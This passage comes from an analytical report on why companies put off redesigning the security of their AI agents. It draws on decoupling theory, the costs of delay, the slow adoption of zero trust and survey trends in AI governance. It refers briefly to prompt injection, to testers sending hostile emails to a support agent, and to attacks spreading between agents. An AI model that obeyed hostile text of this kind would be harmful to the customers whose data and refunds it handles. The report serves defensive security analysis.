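*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation may adopt a rule without changing how it works. The paper distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from its day-to-day work. Organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. These structures make an organisation look responsible and protect it against claims of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.

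Outside expectations are general and often conflict with one another, while daily work is specific. If an organisation enforced every formal rule, it would keep exposing failures and contradictions. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means keeping their formal structure separate from their work. They leave goals vague, delegate to professionals and avoid inspections that might reveal the gap between the two. Outsiders often go along with this. An accrediting body, for example, may accept an organisation's credentials without examining its results.

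Decoupling is likely in AI security because the results are hard to see. A company with a good policy but weak protection can go a year without a known incident, just as a well-protected company can. In the IANS survey, written policies were far more common than technical defences, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, because a policy takes a few weeks to write and a technical defence can take months. A company that is still working on its defences would look the same in a single survey. Unlike a time lag, the theory also predicts that controls will remain rare long after policies are common, and that companies will avoid tests that could embarrass them. A CISO who refuses to let testers send hostile emails to the support agent fits the theory much better than one who asks for the test and hasn't yet fixed what it found.

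Meyer and Rowan say that people in decoupled organisations often work hard to keep things running and assume that their colleagues do the same. Meyer and Rowan don't claim that these organisations are dishonest, or even that they work badly. A support manager may believe that the security team checks the agent's permissions, while the security team believes that the supplier does. The permissions then go unchecked, even though nobody has lied.

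### When waiting pays

A company might also agree that it should rebuild but prefer to wait. Official control overlays for agents are still unfinished, researchers keep publishing new designs, and a supplier may soon sell what the company would otherwise have to build. Waiting can save money and reduces the risk of building something that next year's standard makes obsolete.

Suppose the $384,000 step would save $173,000 a year for many years, so it is worth taking eventually. Waiting a year costs the retailer $173,000 in expected losses. If there is a 70% chance that a supplier will offer a ready-made version for $100,000 by then, waiting lowers the average cost of the step by about $199,000, and the retailer should wait. If the chance is 50%, waiting lowers it by only $142,000, and the retailer should build now.

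For the more dangerous agent, a year's delay costs $2.1 million, over five times the price of the work, so no discount could justify waiting. The retailer could still wait if it removed the agent's access to most customer records in the meantime.

Unfinished standards are a reasonable excuse for postponing a rebuild, but organisations gain little by waiting to add simple controls. A refund cap in the payment system and a separate account for the agent, instead of a login shared with the billing job, will be useful under any likely standard, and a later redesign would probably keep both.

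Companies can also repeat the argument for waiting every year, since a better product is always on the way. A company that is really waiting for something should be able to name it, such as a final NIST overlay or a feature on a supplier's schedule, and say what it will do if that hasn't arrived by a certain date.

### A review of 25 studies

There is little direct research on how organisations change their security for AI. *Organizational Adaptation to Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Nott, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published from 2022 to 2025 and found that organisations adapted gradually, mostly by adding AI to their existing frameworks instead of replacing them. Central banks, for instance, tried AI in low-risk settings before extending it to critical systems. Organisations with mature security programmes seemed better prepared, while old systems made adapting harder. Large organisations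 had more money but also more departments to coordinate.

All the theories in this section would predict gradual change, so the finding isn't evidence for one over the others. A bank may start with a low-risk pilot because it has calculated the returns, because its old systems leave no alternative, or because it wants to see what other banks do.

The review also has serious limits, many of which Nott points out. It relies on public documents, and organisations seldom publish their failures. All 25 studies reported benefits from AI. Nott had only the abstracts for 15 of them, and nine concerned finance. He worked alone, so no second researcher checked how he classified the studies. His method can't compare outcomes between organisations, so he overstates the evidence when he calls security maturity the most significant "predictor" of success.

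Most importantly, the review focuses on security teams that use AI for defence. Only two of the 25 studies identified new AI threats. A bank that carefully adds a language model to its threat detection may have done nothing to protect its own AI customer service agent. The review is therefore reasonable evidence about how security teams adopt new technology, but weak evidence about why they don't redesign AI systems.

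### What happened with zero trust

Zero trust is a security redesign with a longer history. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, proposed it under that name in 2010. It requires checking every request, which for most organisations means changing how identity, networks and applications work together. No single product can do this.

For about ten years, zero trust was only advice. NIST published a description of the architecture in 2020. In May 2021, a few months after attackers were found to have entered several US agencies through a SolarWinds software update, President Biden ordered agencies to plan for zero trust. The White House budget office then set specific goals for the end of fiscal year 2024 in a January 2022 memo, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. CISA published a model for measuring progress in June 2021 and a second version in April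 2023.

The contractor GDIT surveyed 300 federal leaders who influence technology decisions. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, two-thirds said they would meet the requirements on time or early, and another 21% expected to come close. The deadline was 30 September 2024. Five weeks later, agencies had to send the White House updated plans, with particular attention to their most valuable and sensitive systems, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades*.

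The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published *Cybersecurity* on 18 November 2026. Bracken (2026) reports in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that most of the large agencies had fully developed plans, but only five had implemented the guidance from the budget office and NIST: the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. GAO's report came more than two years after the deadline and 16 years after Kindervag's proposal.

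The survey and the audit don't measure quite the same thing. Several of the 300 leaders may have worked at the same agency, and some may have interpreted the requirements more loosely than the auditors did. An agency that has done most of the work also isn't counted among the five. Even so, the leaders' expectations were probably far too optimistic, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which CISOs predict or rate their own progress on AI.

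The Defense Department has a separate deadline for implementing zero trust, the end of fiscal year 2027. By February 2025 its 58 components had completed 14% of the activities needed to reach the department's target level, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That percentage counts activities, which may differ greatly in size, so it doesn't measure how well the networks were protected. A few months later, GAO (2025) reviewed 24 of the department's business technology programmes and found that four had no plan to implement zero trust by the deadline.

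Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) lists identity management and data tagging as particular difficulties. A company redesigning its agents would face similar problems, because it has to give each agent its own identity and apply trust labels, which are a form of data tagging. The official guidance on agents also assumes that much of zero trust is already in place, so a company that never adopted zero trust may have to do that work first.

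It is hard to say what drove adoption, because every agency received much the same orders at about the same time. The sequence suggests that a serious breach led to the orders, and that agencies given deadlines produced plans much faster than they produced working systems. Progress was also uneven. In March 2026 the chief information officer of a defence security agency, quoted by MeriTalk, said that other parts of the department hadn't all moved at the same rate as hers.

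Agencies had NIST's architecture, a binding order and a deadline, and most still hadn't finished, which suggests that organisations aren't mainly waiting for settled standards. Inertia is a more plausible explanation, given the age and size of their systems. The gap between plans and implementation also resembles decoupling, in which organisations adopt formal policies without changing what they do, though organisations that intend to carry out their plans also have to make them first.

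The comparison is limited because zero trust affects an agency's whole network, whereas the retailer could rebuild one support agent in a few months. Agencies also depend on budgets from Congress and don't lose customers after a breach. The slow pace of zero trust makes it unfair to accuse a company of refusing to act just because it hasn't redesigned its AI systems within two years. But it also suggests that a company that says it will redesign them eventually may take a very long time if nobody checks.

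### Sound judgement or risk passed to customers

The best case for security teams that put off a rebuild starts with how little damage many AI agents can do. If refunds are capped at $50 and the agent can't read other customers' records, a rebuild would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to address a small remaining risk. The same money could fix misconfigured cloud systems, which were involved in more of the AI incidents in IBM's 2026 study than prompt injection was. The newest models also resist most of the fixed attacks that researchers have tried. Redesigned agents complete fewer tasks, and today's design may be out of date by the time developers finish building it. A CISO can therefore reasonably cap the damage, monitor the logs and wait for a better product.

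On this view, the critics also compare a real system with an imagined replacement. A rebuild takes experienced developers away from other work and can introduce new faults. If it goes badly, customers wait longer for refunds they are owed. Under Hannan and Freeman's theory, successful organisations may have survived partly because they were cautious about such changes.

The critics' strongest argument is that companies leave other people's losses out of this calculation. Customers can't see how the support agent works and had no say in its design. Many have no practical way to avoid it, and some will never learn where a thief got their address. The company saves on wages from the first day. If it doesn't record what its agents read, it can also call its risk low because it has seen no attacks. Companies that restructure their products to add agents, then call a security redesign too disruptive,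 are willing to accept disruption for the agents but not for security.

The economic defence of delay also justifies less than its supporters tend to assume. It can justify spending no more than $216,000, but not skipping the cheap measures that sum would buy. The IANS survey and IBM's breach study suggest that many companies lack these measures. An organisation that hasn't decided who is accountable for AI security can hardly have weighed the costs and chosen to wait.

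The case for delay is therefore good for an agent with limited permissions, basic controls and working logs, but weak for one that can read a whole customer database, because the possible loss is large and customers would bear much of it. Many agents fall between these two, and for those whose risk nobody has measured, neither side can yet prove its case.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

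Surveys of whether companies have redesigned their agents can't show why they did or didn't. Researchers can tell the possible explanations apart by looking at which agents companies rebuild first and what makes them rebuild faster.

| Explanation | Agents that companies should rebuild first | What should speed up rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Limited returns (Gordon and Loeb) | Those that could cost the company most | Cheaper redesigns |
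| Losses that fall on others (Anderson and Moore) | Those that put the company's own money at risk | A duty to compensate customers |
| Structural inertia (Hannan and Freeman) | New ones with few links to old systems | Replacement of the old systems for other reasons |
| Policies apart from daily work (Meyer and Rowan) | Those that outsiders really test | Independent tests with published results |
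| Waiting | Those with settled standards and ready-made products | Final standards and better products |

Researchers could start by studying companies that run several agents. If a company has rebuilt the agent that pays refunds but not the one that reads medical complaints, and the two would cost about the same to rebuild, the difference probably comes from who bears the loss. If it has rebuilt whichever agent was newest, inertia is the better explanation. Comparing agents within one company also avoids the differences in size, sector and budget that make surveys hard to interpret.

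A change in liability would be a stronger test. Suppose one country made companies compensate customers for data leaked by an AI agent, while a similar neighbour didn't. If companies in the first country then quickly restricted what their agents could read, that would suggest the work had been feasible and they had been passing the risk to customers. If they paid the claims and changed nothing, either the risk was small or the rebuild was as hard as their security teams had said.

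Companies' own records could help sooner. A sound decision to wait leaves a written record, such as an estimate of the loss that includes losses to customers, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and a review date. An auditor could ask the retailer for this record, then send the support agent a few hostile emails to check whether the estimate was realistic.

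## Whether the gap widens or closes as AI spreads

Surveys that have repeated the same question show that a growing share of organisations have rules for AI and check AI tools before using them. But AI use has grown over the same years, and companies that already used AI have begun to give it more to do. The number of organisations without protection can therefore rise even as the share with it grows. For a company that puts off rebuilding its agents, the problem may not shrink even as staff learn and suppliers improve their products.

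### Surveys that repeated a question

Cybersecurity Dive describes a KPMG survey in which 20% of organisations still experimenting with AI felt confident about managing its risks, against 49% of AI leaders. KPMG concluded that governance gets stronger as AI becomes part of a company's operations. But it compared different organisations at one time, and showing a trend requires measuring the same thing at least twice. The leaders may also have been better at managing risk before they used any AI.

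The longest series of polls on AI policies comes from ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, governance and security. In its *AI policies are low, use is high, and adversaries are taking advantage* (2023), 10% of respondents' organisations had a formal, comprehensive policy on generative AI. The next poll, reported in *The AI reality*, covered AI in general, and the figure was 15%. It rose to 28% in *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025) and 38% in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

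The largest jump is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), where the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The consulting firm McKinsey scores organisations from 0 to 4 on how far they have put "responsible AI" practices in place, and security is only one part of that score. The average was 2.0 in *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* and 2.3 in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026).

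| Survey | Sample | What it measured | Result | Change in wording or sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, 2023 | – | Formal, comprehensive policy | 10% | Generative AI only |
| ISACA, 2024 | 3,270 | AI policy | 15% | All AI; looser description of the policy |
| ISACA, 2025 | 3,029 | Formal, comprehensive AI policy | 28% | – |
| ISACA, 2026 | Over 3,400 | Formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% | – |
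| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 321 | Process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 37% | – |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | 804 | Process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 64% | Sample more than doubled |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Over 750 leaders | Average maturity, 0 to 4 | 2.0 | Four areas scored |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 500 organisations | Average maturity, 0 to 4 | 2.3 | Fifth area added, on agents |

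ISACA's respondents aren't a random sample of companies, so the 38% may be too high or too low. But if the same kinds of people answer each year, the error stays roughly the same, and the trend is more reliable than any single year's figure. The increase from 10% to 15% means little because the subject of the question changed. The 23-point rise since 2024 is much more reliable, and the real increase was even larger if the 2024 figure also counted some looser policies.

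The World Economic Forum's 27-point increase is far too big to be sampling error, which would be about 6 points either way in random samples of this size. But a change in who answered could explain some of it, because both samples were volunteers and the later survey had two and a half times as many respondents.

The 64% is made up of 40% that review their AI tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once. The World Economic Forum calls the 40% a clear sign of progress towards continuous checking. That may be right, but 37% had some process the year before, and if all of them reviewed periodically, the share doing so has risen by only 3 points.

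Official British surveys use random samples, but they can't yet show a trend for AI. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Home Office and the government's science and technology department (DSIT), included questions on AI for the first time. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it and another 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months. The AI questions in DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) were also new, and DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* covered only key sectors. The next breaches survey should give some idea of how many businesses kept to their plans.

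The overall share can also rise while some companies slip back. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same British organisations from year to year, and covers general security rather than AI. Between two interviews, 31% of organisations took up a main security standard and 20% dropped one. Companies may lose AI policies just as easily, for instance when the person who maintains them leaves.

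### How much AI use has grown

Adoption figures also have problems with wording. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's series on business use, whose definition has changed several times since 2017. ONS, Britain's statistics office, counts firms that use at least one AI technology. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed 200 British business leaders for its *2026 Adoption and Risk Survey* (2026), the third in an annual series.

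| Measure of use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA: employees use AI, in respondents' view | – | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| ISACA: employees use generative AI, in respondents' view | Over 40% | 60% | – | 81% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues: AI in at least one business function | 55% | 72%, later 78% | 88% (now "regular use") | 89% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues: scaling AI agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | – | – | 27% | 40% |
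| Tinkoff and colleagues: scaling AI agents, smaller organisations | – | – | 22% | 22% |
| ONS: UK firms with 10 or more staff | 12% | – | – | 35% |
| Gallagher: AI introduced in parts of the business, UK | 20% | 39% | – | 49% |

The surveys report different levels of AI use because they asked different people about different things. An executive may count any AI in the company, while a smaller firm may not count a free chatbot as business use. But every measure except agent use at smaller organisations rose between its first and last readings.

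Among the organisations in McKinsey's surveys, basic adoption has almost stopped growing because nearly all of them already use AI. Agent use grew in the past year, but only at large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues separately analysed the 552 people who answered in both years and got the same overall findings, so a change in respondents probably doesn't explain the rise in agent use.

British firms are at an earlier stage. Their use of AI has nearly tripled since late 2023, but the average firm using AI has gone only from 1.4 AI technologies to 1.6, and 10% of these firms describe their use as extensive. This makes adoption look shallow, as the ONS says, but the number of technologies a firm uses is a poor guide to its exposure. If the retailer's support agent drafts replies this year and issues refunds next year, the retailer still uses one language model.

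### Why both answers can be true

Suppose 400 firms use AI and 30% of them govern it properly, leaving 280 that don't. A few years later, 800 firms use AI and 50% govern it properly, leaving 400 that don't. The share of firms governing AI properly has risen, but 120 more firms are exposed, so a report of either trend would be accurate.

If *N* firms use AI and a share *g* of them govern it, then *N*(1 − *g*) firms use it without governing it. If *N* doubles, the ungoverned share has to halve to keep that number steady. In the example, the governed share would have to reach 65%.

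ISACA's polls give a rough measure of the gap between AI use and policy. In 2024, 70% of respondents said employees at their organisation used AI, and 15% said it had a formal policy. At least 55% (70 minus 15) were therefore at organisations where employees used AI without a formal policy. The same subtraction gives at least 53% for 2025 and at least 52% for 2026. The share with a formal policy more than doubled over this period, but the minimum share using AI without one fell by only three points.

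The share of organisations using AI without a full policy was between 55% and 70% in 2024 and between 52% and 62% in 2026, so it may have fallen considerably or even risen a little. The true share could be above the low end of each range because some organisations may have a policy but not use AI. Many of the organisations without a full policy had some rules, since 30% of respondents in 2026 reported a limited policy.

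The number of British firms using AI without security practices has almost certainly grown. In late 2023, 12 in every 100 firms with ten or more staff used AI, so at most 12 could have been using it without such practices. By June 2026, 35 in 100 used it. Unless about two-thirds of those 35 had security practices, more than 12 were using AI without them.

The breaches survey suggests that far fewer than two-thirds do. Its 24% figure includes businesses that were only considering AI, which have less reason to have practices in place. But even if every business with such practices already used AI, they would make up only about 35% of users. The survey also includes firms with fewer than ten staff, and larger firms probably do better, but their share would have to be nearly double that 35% to reach two-thirds.

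Among the organisations in the international surveys, the number using AI without a process for assessing it may have fallen. The share of World Economic Forum respondents without such a process fell from 63% to 36%. Over roughly the same year, AI use among the organisations in McKinsey's surveys rose from 78% to 88%. If the World Economic Forum's percentages applied to those organisations, the number using AI without a process would have dropped from 49 to 32 in every 100. Combining two surveys gives only a rough estimate, but the number falls because most organisations already used AI, which left too few new users to offset the improvement.

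The gap may therefore be closing in groups where nearly every organisation already uses AI, but not in those still adopting it, such as British firms in general. Netskope's traffic records resemble the British figures, since the share of AI users on personal accounts fell while the number of people using such accounts probably grew.

### More agents in one company

Once nearly every large company uses AI, the number of companies using it is a poor measure of how their exposure changes. Exposure then has to be calculated within each company.

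Suppose the retailer runs 10 AI agents, and 3 of them have accounts limited to what their tasks need. Two years later it runs 40, and 24 have such accounts. The share with least privilege has risen from 30% to 60%, but the number with overly broad access has also risen, from 7 to 16.

Those 16 may also be able to do more than the original 7. If each of the 7 could reach two company systems, an attacker had 14 routes from a misled agent into a system, but if each of the 16 can reach five, the attacker has 80. Agents that send requests to one another add to the problem, because an attack on one may spread to others, as Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated. Ten agents that can all contact each other form 45 pairs, and forty form 780.

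Sixteen agents with 80 routes could be less dangerous than 7 agents with 14 if the 16 only read product descriptions and delivery times and the 7 include a support agent with an unlimited refund tool. To judge whether its exposure has grown, the retailer would have to record what each agent can reach, whether it can change anything there, and what limits apply outside the model.

No survey has collected that information twice. The World Economic Forum warns that agents can accumulate excessive privileges without strong governance, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The growth in agents at large companies makes wider access likely, since an agent isn't much use without access to a company's systems, but the growth doesn't show whether controls have kept up.

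Companies with policies may also be taking on more of this risk. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a survey that Google paid for, 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines. A policy may make a board comfortable enough to approve an agent. The company would then count as better governed in one survey and as a heavier user of agents in another, but its exposure could have risen or fallen.

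### The four gaps separately

The policy gap is narrowing, at least when measured by the share of organisations that have an AI policy. ISACA's figure rose by 13 points in the first year and 10 in the second, and the World Economic Forum's series shows the same trend. But a policy can go out of date without affecting these results. If the retailer wrote rules for chatbots in 2024 that never mentioned agents, it would probably still report an AI policy in 2026, although nobody has decided how large a refund the support agent may issue.

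The evidence on the knowledge gap is mixed. The share of organisations that train all employees on AI rose from 6% in 2023 to 22% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, according to ISACA. Over roughly the same period, the share with no AI training fell from 54% to 40%, and then to 32% in 2025. But this training is about AI in general, and trials of phishing lessons give little reason to assume that courses change behaviour.

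McKinsey's surveys suggest the opposite. The share of respondents naming knowledge and training gaps as a barrier to responsible AI rose from 51% to nearly 60%. This doesn't necessarily mean that staff know less, because a company may discover that nobody knows how to put controls on its agents only when it first tries. The 2026 respondents also all had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, which may have made them more aware of gaps in their colleagues' knowledge. No one has tested developers' knowledge of prompt injection in one year and again in another.

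There is no good repeated measurement of the enforcement gap. The closest is whether companies assess AI tools before deploying them, but a company can find a problem and deploy the tool anyway. ISACA (2026) reports that 12% of respondents' organisations have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and test it regularly, but this is a single measurement. Among organisations with AI incidents in IBM's breach studies, the share lacking proper access controls fell from 97% to 92%, which could be chance.

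There are no repeated measurements of the design gap. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about redesign twice, but they asked about business workflows. Among the companies that profit most from AI, the share that had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it rose from 55% to nearly three-quarters. Only 92 respondents were in this group in 2026, and a redesigned workflow can be less secure than the old one. The researchers could easily add a question about whether the company had separated the parts of its agents that read outside text from the parts that act.

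Incident counts don't show whether the gap is widening or closing either. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's surveys reported AI incidents in each of the two years, while the share rose from 13% to 21% among the breached organisations in IBM's studies. McKinsey's incidents needn't involve an attacker. A steady 8% while AI use rose might mean that use is becoming safer, or that companies still don't notice most incidents. Organisations in the McKinsey survey were less confident in their incident response than the year before.

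### What could change the direction

Binding rules have had little chance to show an effect. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so practice before and after them can't yet be compared. The duty to support AI literacy has applied since February 2025, and ISACA's figure for training rose afterwards. But ISACA's polls are worldwide, and the figure had already risen from 6% to 22% by the 2025 poll, so the duty may not explain the rise. McKinsey found that some regulatory frameworks were seen as having less influence on companies' AI practices than in its previous survey. The postponements may be one reason, though McKinsey suggests that companies now see more business value in trustworthy AI. The history of zero trust suggests that a deadline would produce plans much sooner than rebuilt systems.

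Customers can change ordinary security practice. In the DSIT and Home Office survey, the share of large British businesses that required suppliers to hold a security certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year. The share requiring Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls, rose from 10% to 26%. Over the same year, the share of small businesses holding that certificate rose from 5% to 12%. The timing alone doesn't prove that customers caused the rise among small businesses, but one small firm told interviewers it was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it".

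Insurers apply similar pressure. One charity said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without Cyber Essentials, and another was considering the stricter version mainly to get cheaper cover. Some organisations can't comply even when they want to. A large manufacturer said its machines run on old software that wouldn't qualify.

None of this yet pushes companies to secure their AI systems in particular. Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates, so the retailer could hold the certificate while its support agent had no refund limit. Customers would have to ask for AI controls by name, perhaps by citing the European standard EN 304 223, and no repeated survey has measured whether they do. Insurers may have even less influence for now, because they can hardly set conditions for a risk that companies haven't asked them to cover.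 Recamara's *UK businesses bullish on AI* reports that formal governance and the transfer of risk to insurers both lag behind adoption among the businesses Gallagher surveyed.

Suppliers could narrow the gap fastest by making their products safer, because one change reaches every customer. Replit, for example, separated test and live databases. Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that switching to a newer model can also help, though an attacker who adapts may still get through.

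But suppliers can also widen the gap by switching on AI features with little notice, as some did at the Australian infrastructure operators. A company's exposure can then grow without anyone there deciding to use more AI. Nobody has tracked the default settings of agent products over several years, so it is unknown whether the gap is widening or closing overall.

Attackers' use of AI could push companies to act, but it would raise their losses first. In the World Economic Forum's surveys, the share of respondents who named attackers' growing capabilities as their main concern about generative AI fell from 47% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while the share who named data leaks rose from 22% to 34%. The sample changed, but the shift suggests that security leaders are paying more attention to their own use of AI.

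The British figures show no surge in successful or attempted attacks up to the end of 2025. The share of businesses reporting any breach or attack fell from 50% in 2023/2024 to 43% the following year and stayed there. The share reporting phishing fell from 42% to 38% over the two years, even though interviewees thought phishing had become easier. These figures include only attacks that businesses noticed, and businesses may not notice convincing emails written by AI.

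Companies' responses to an attack depend heavily on whether it harms them. In DSIT's survey of the same organisations over time, those that suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to improve on the five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview, while those that had only minor incidents showed no clear change. The harmed organisations may also have started with weaker controls, and so had more to improve. On this evidence, the retailer is more likely to cap its agent's refunds after a costly theft than after a failed attempt. News of an attack on another company led some organisations to run extra checks or release money for security, but others heard the same news and decided that their systems were secure enough.
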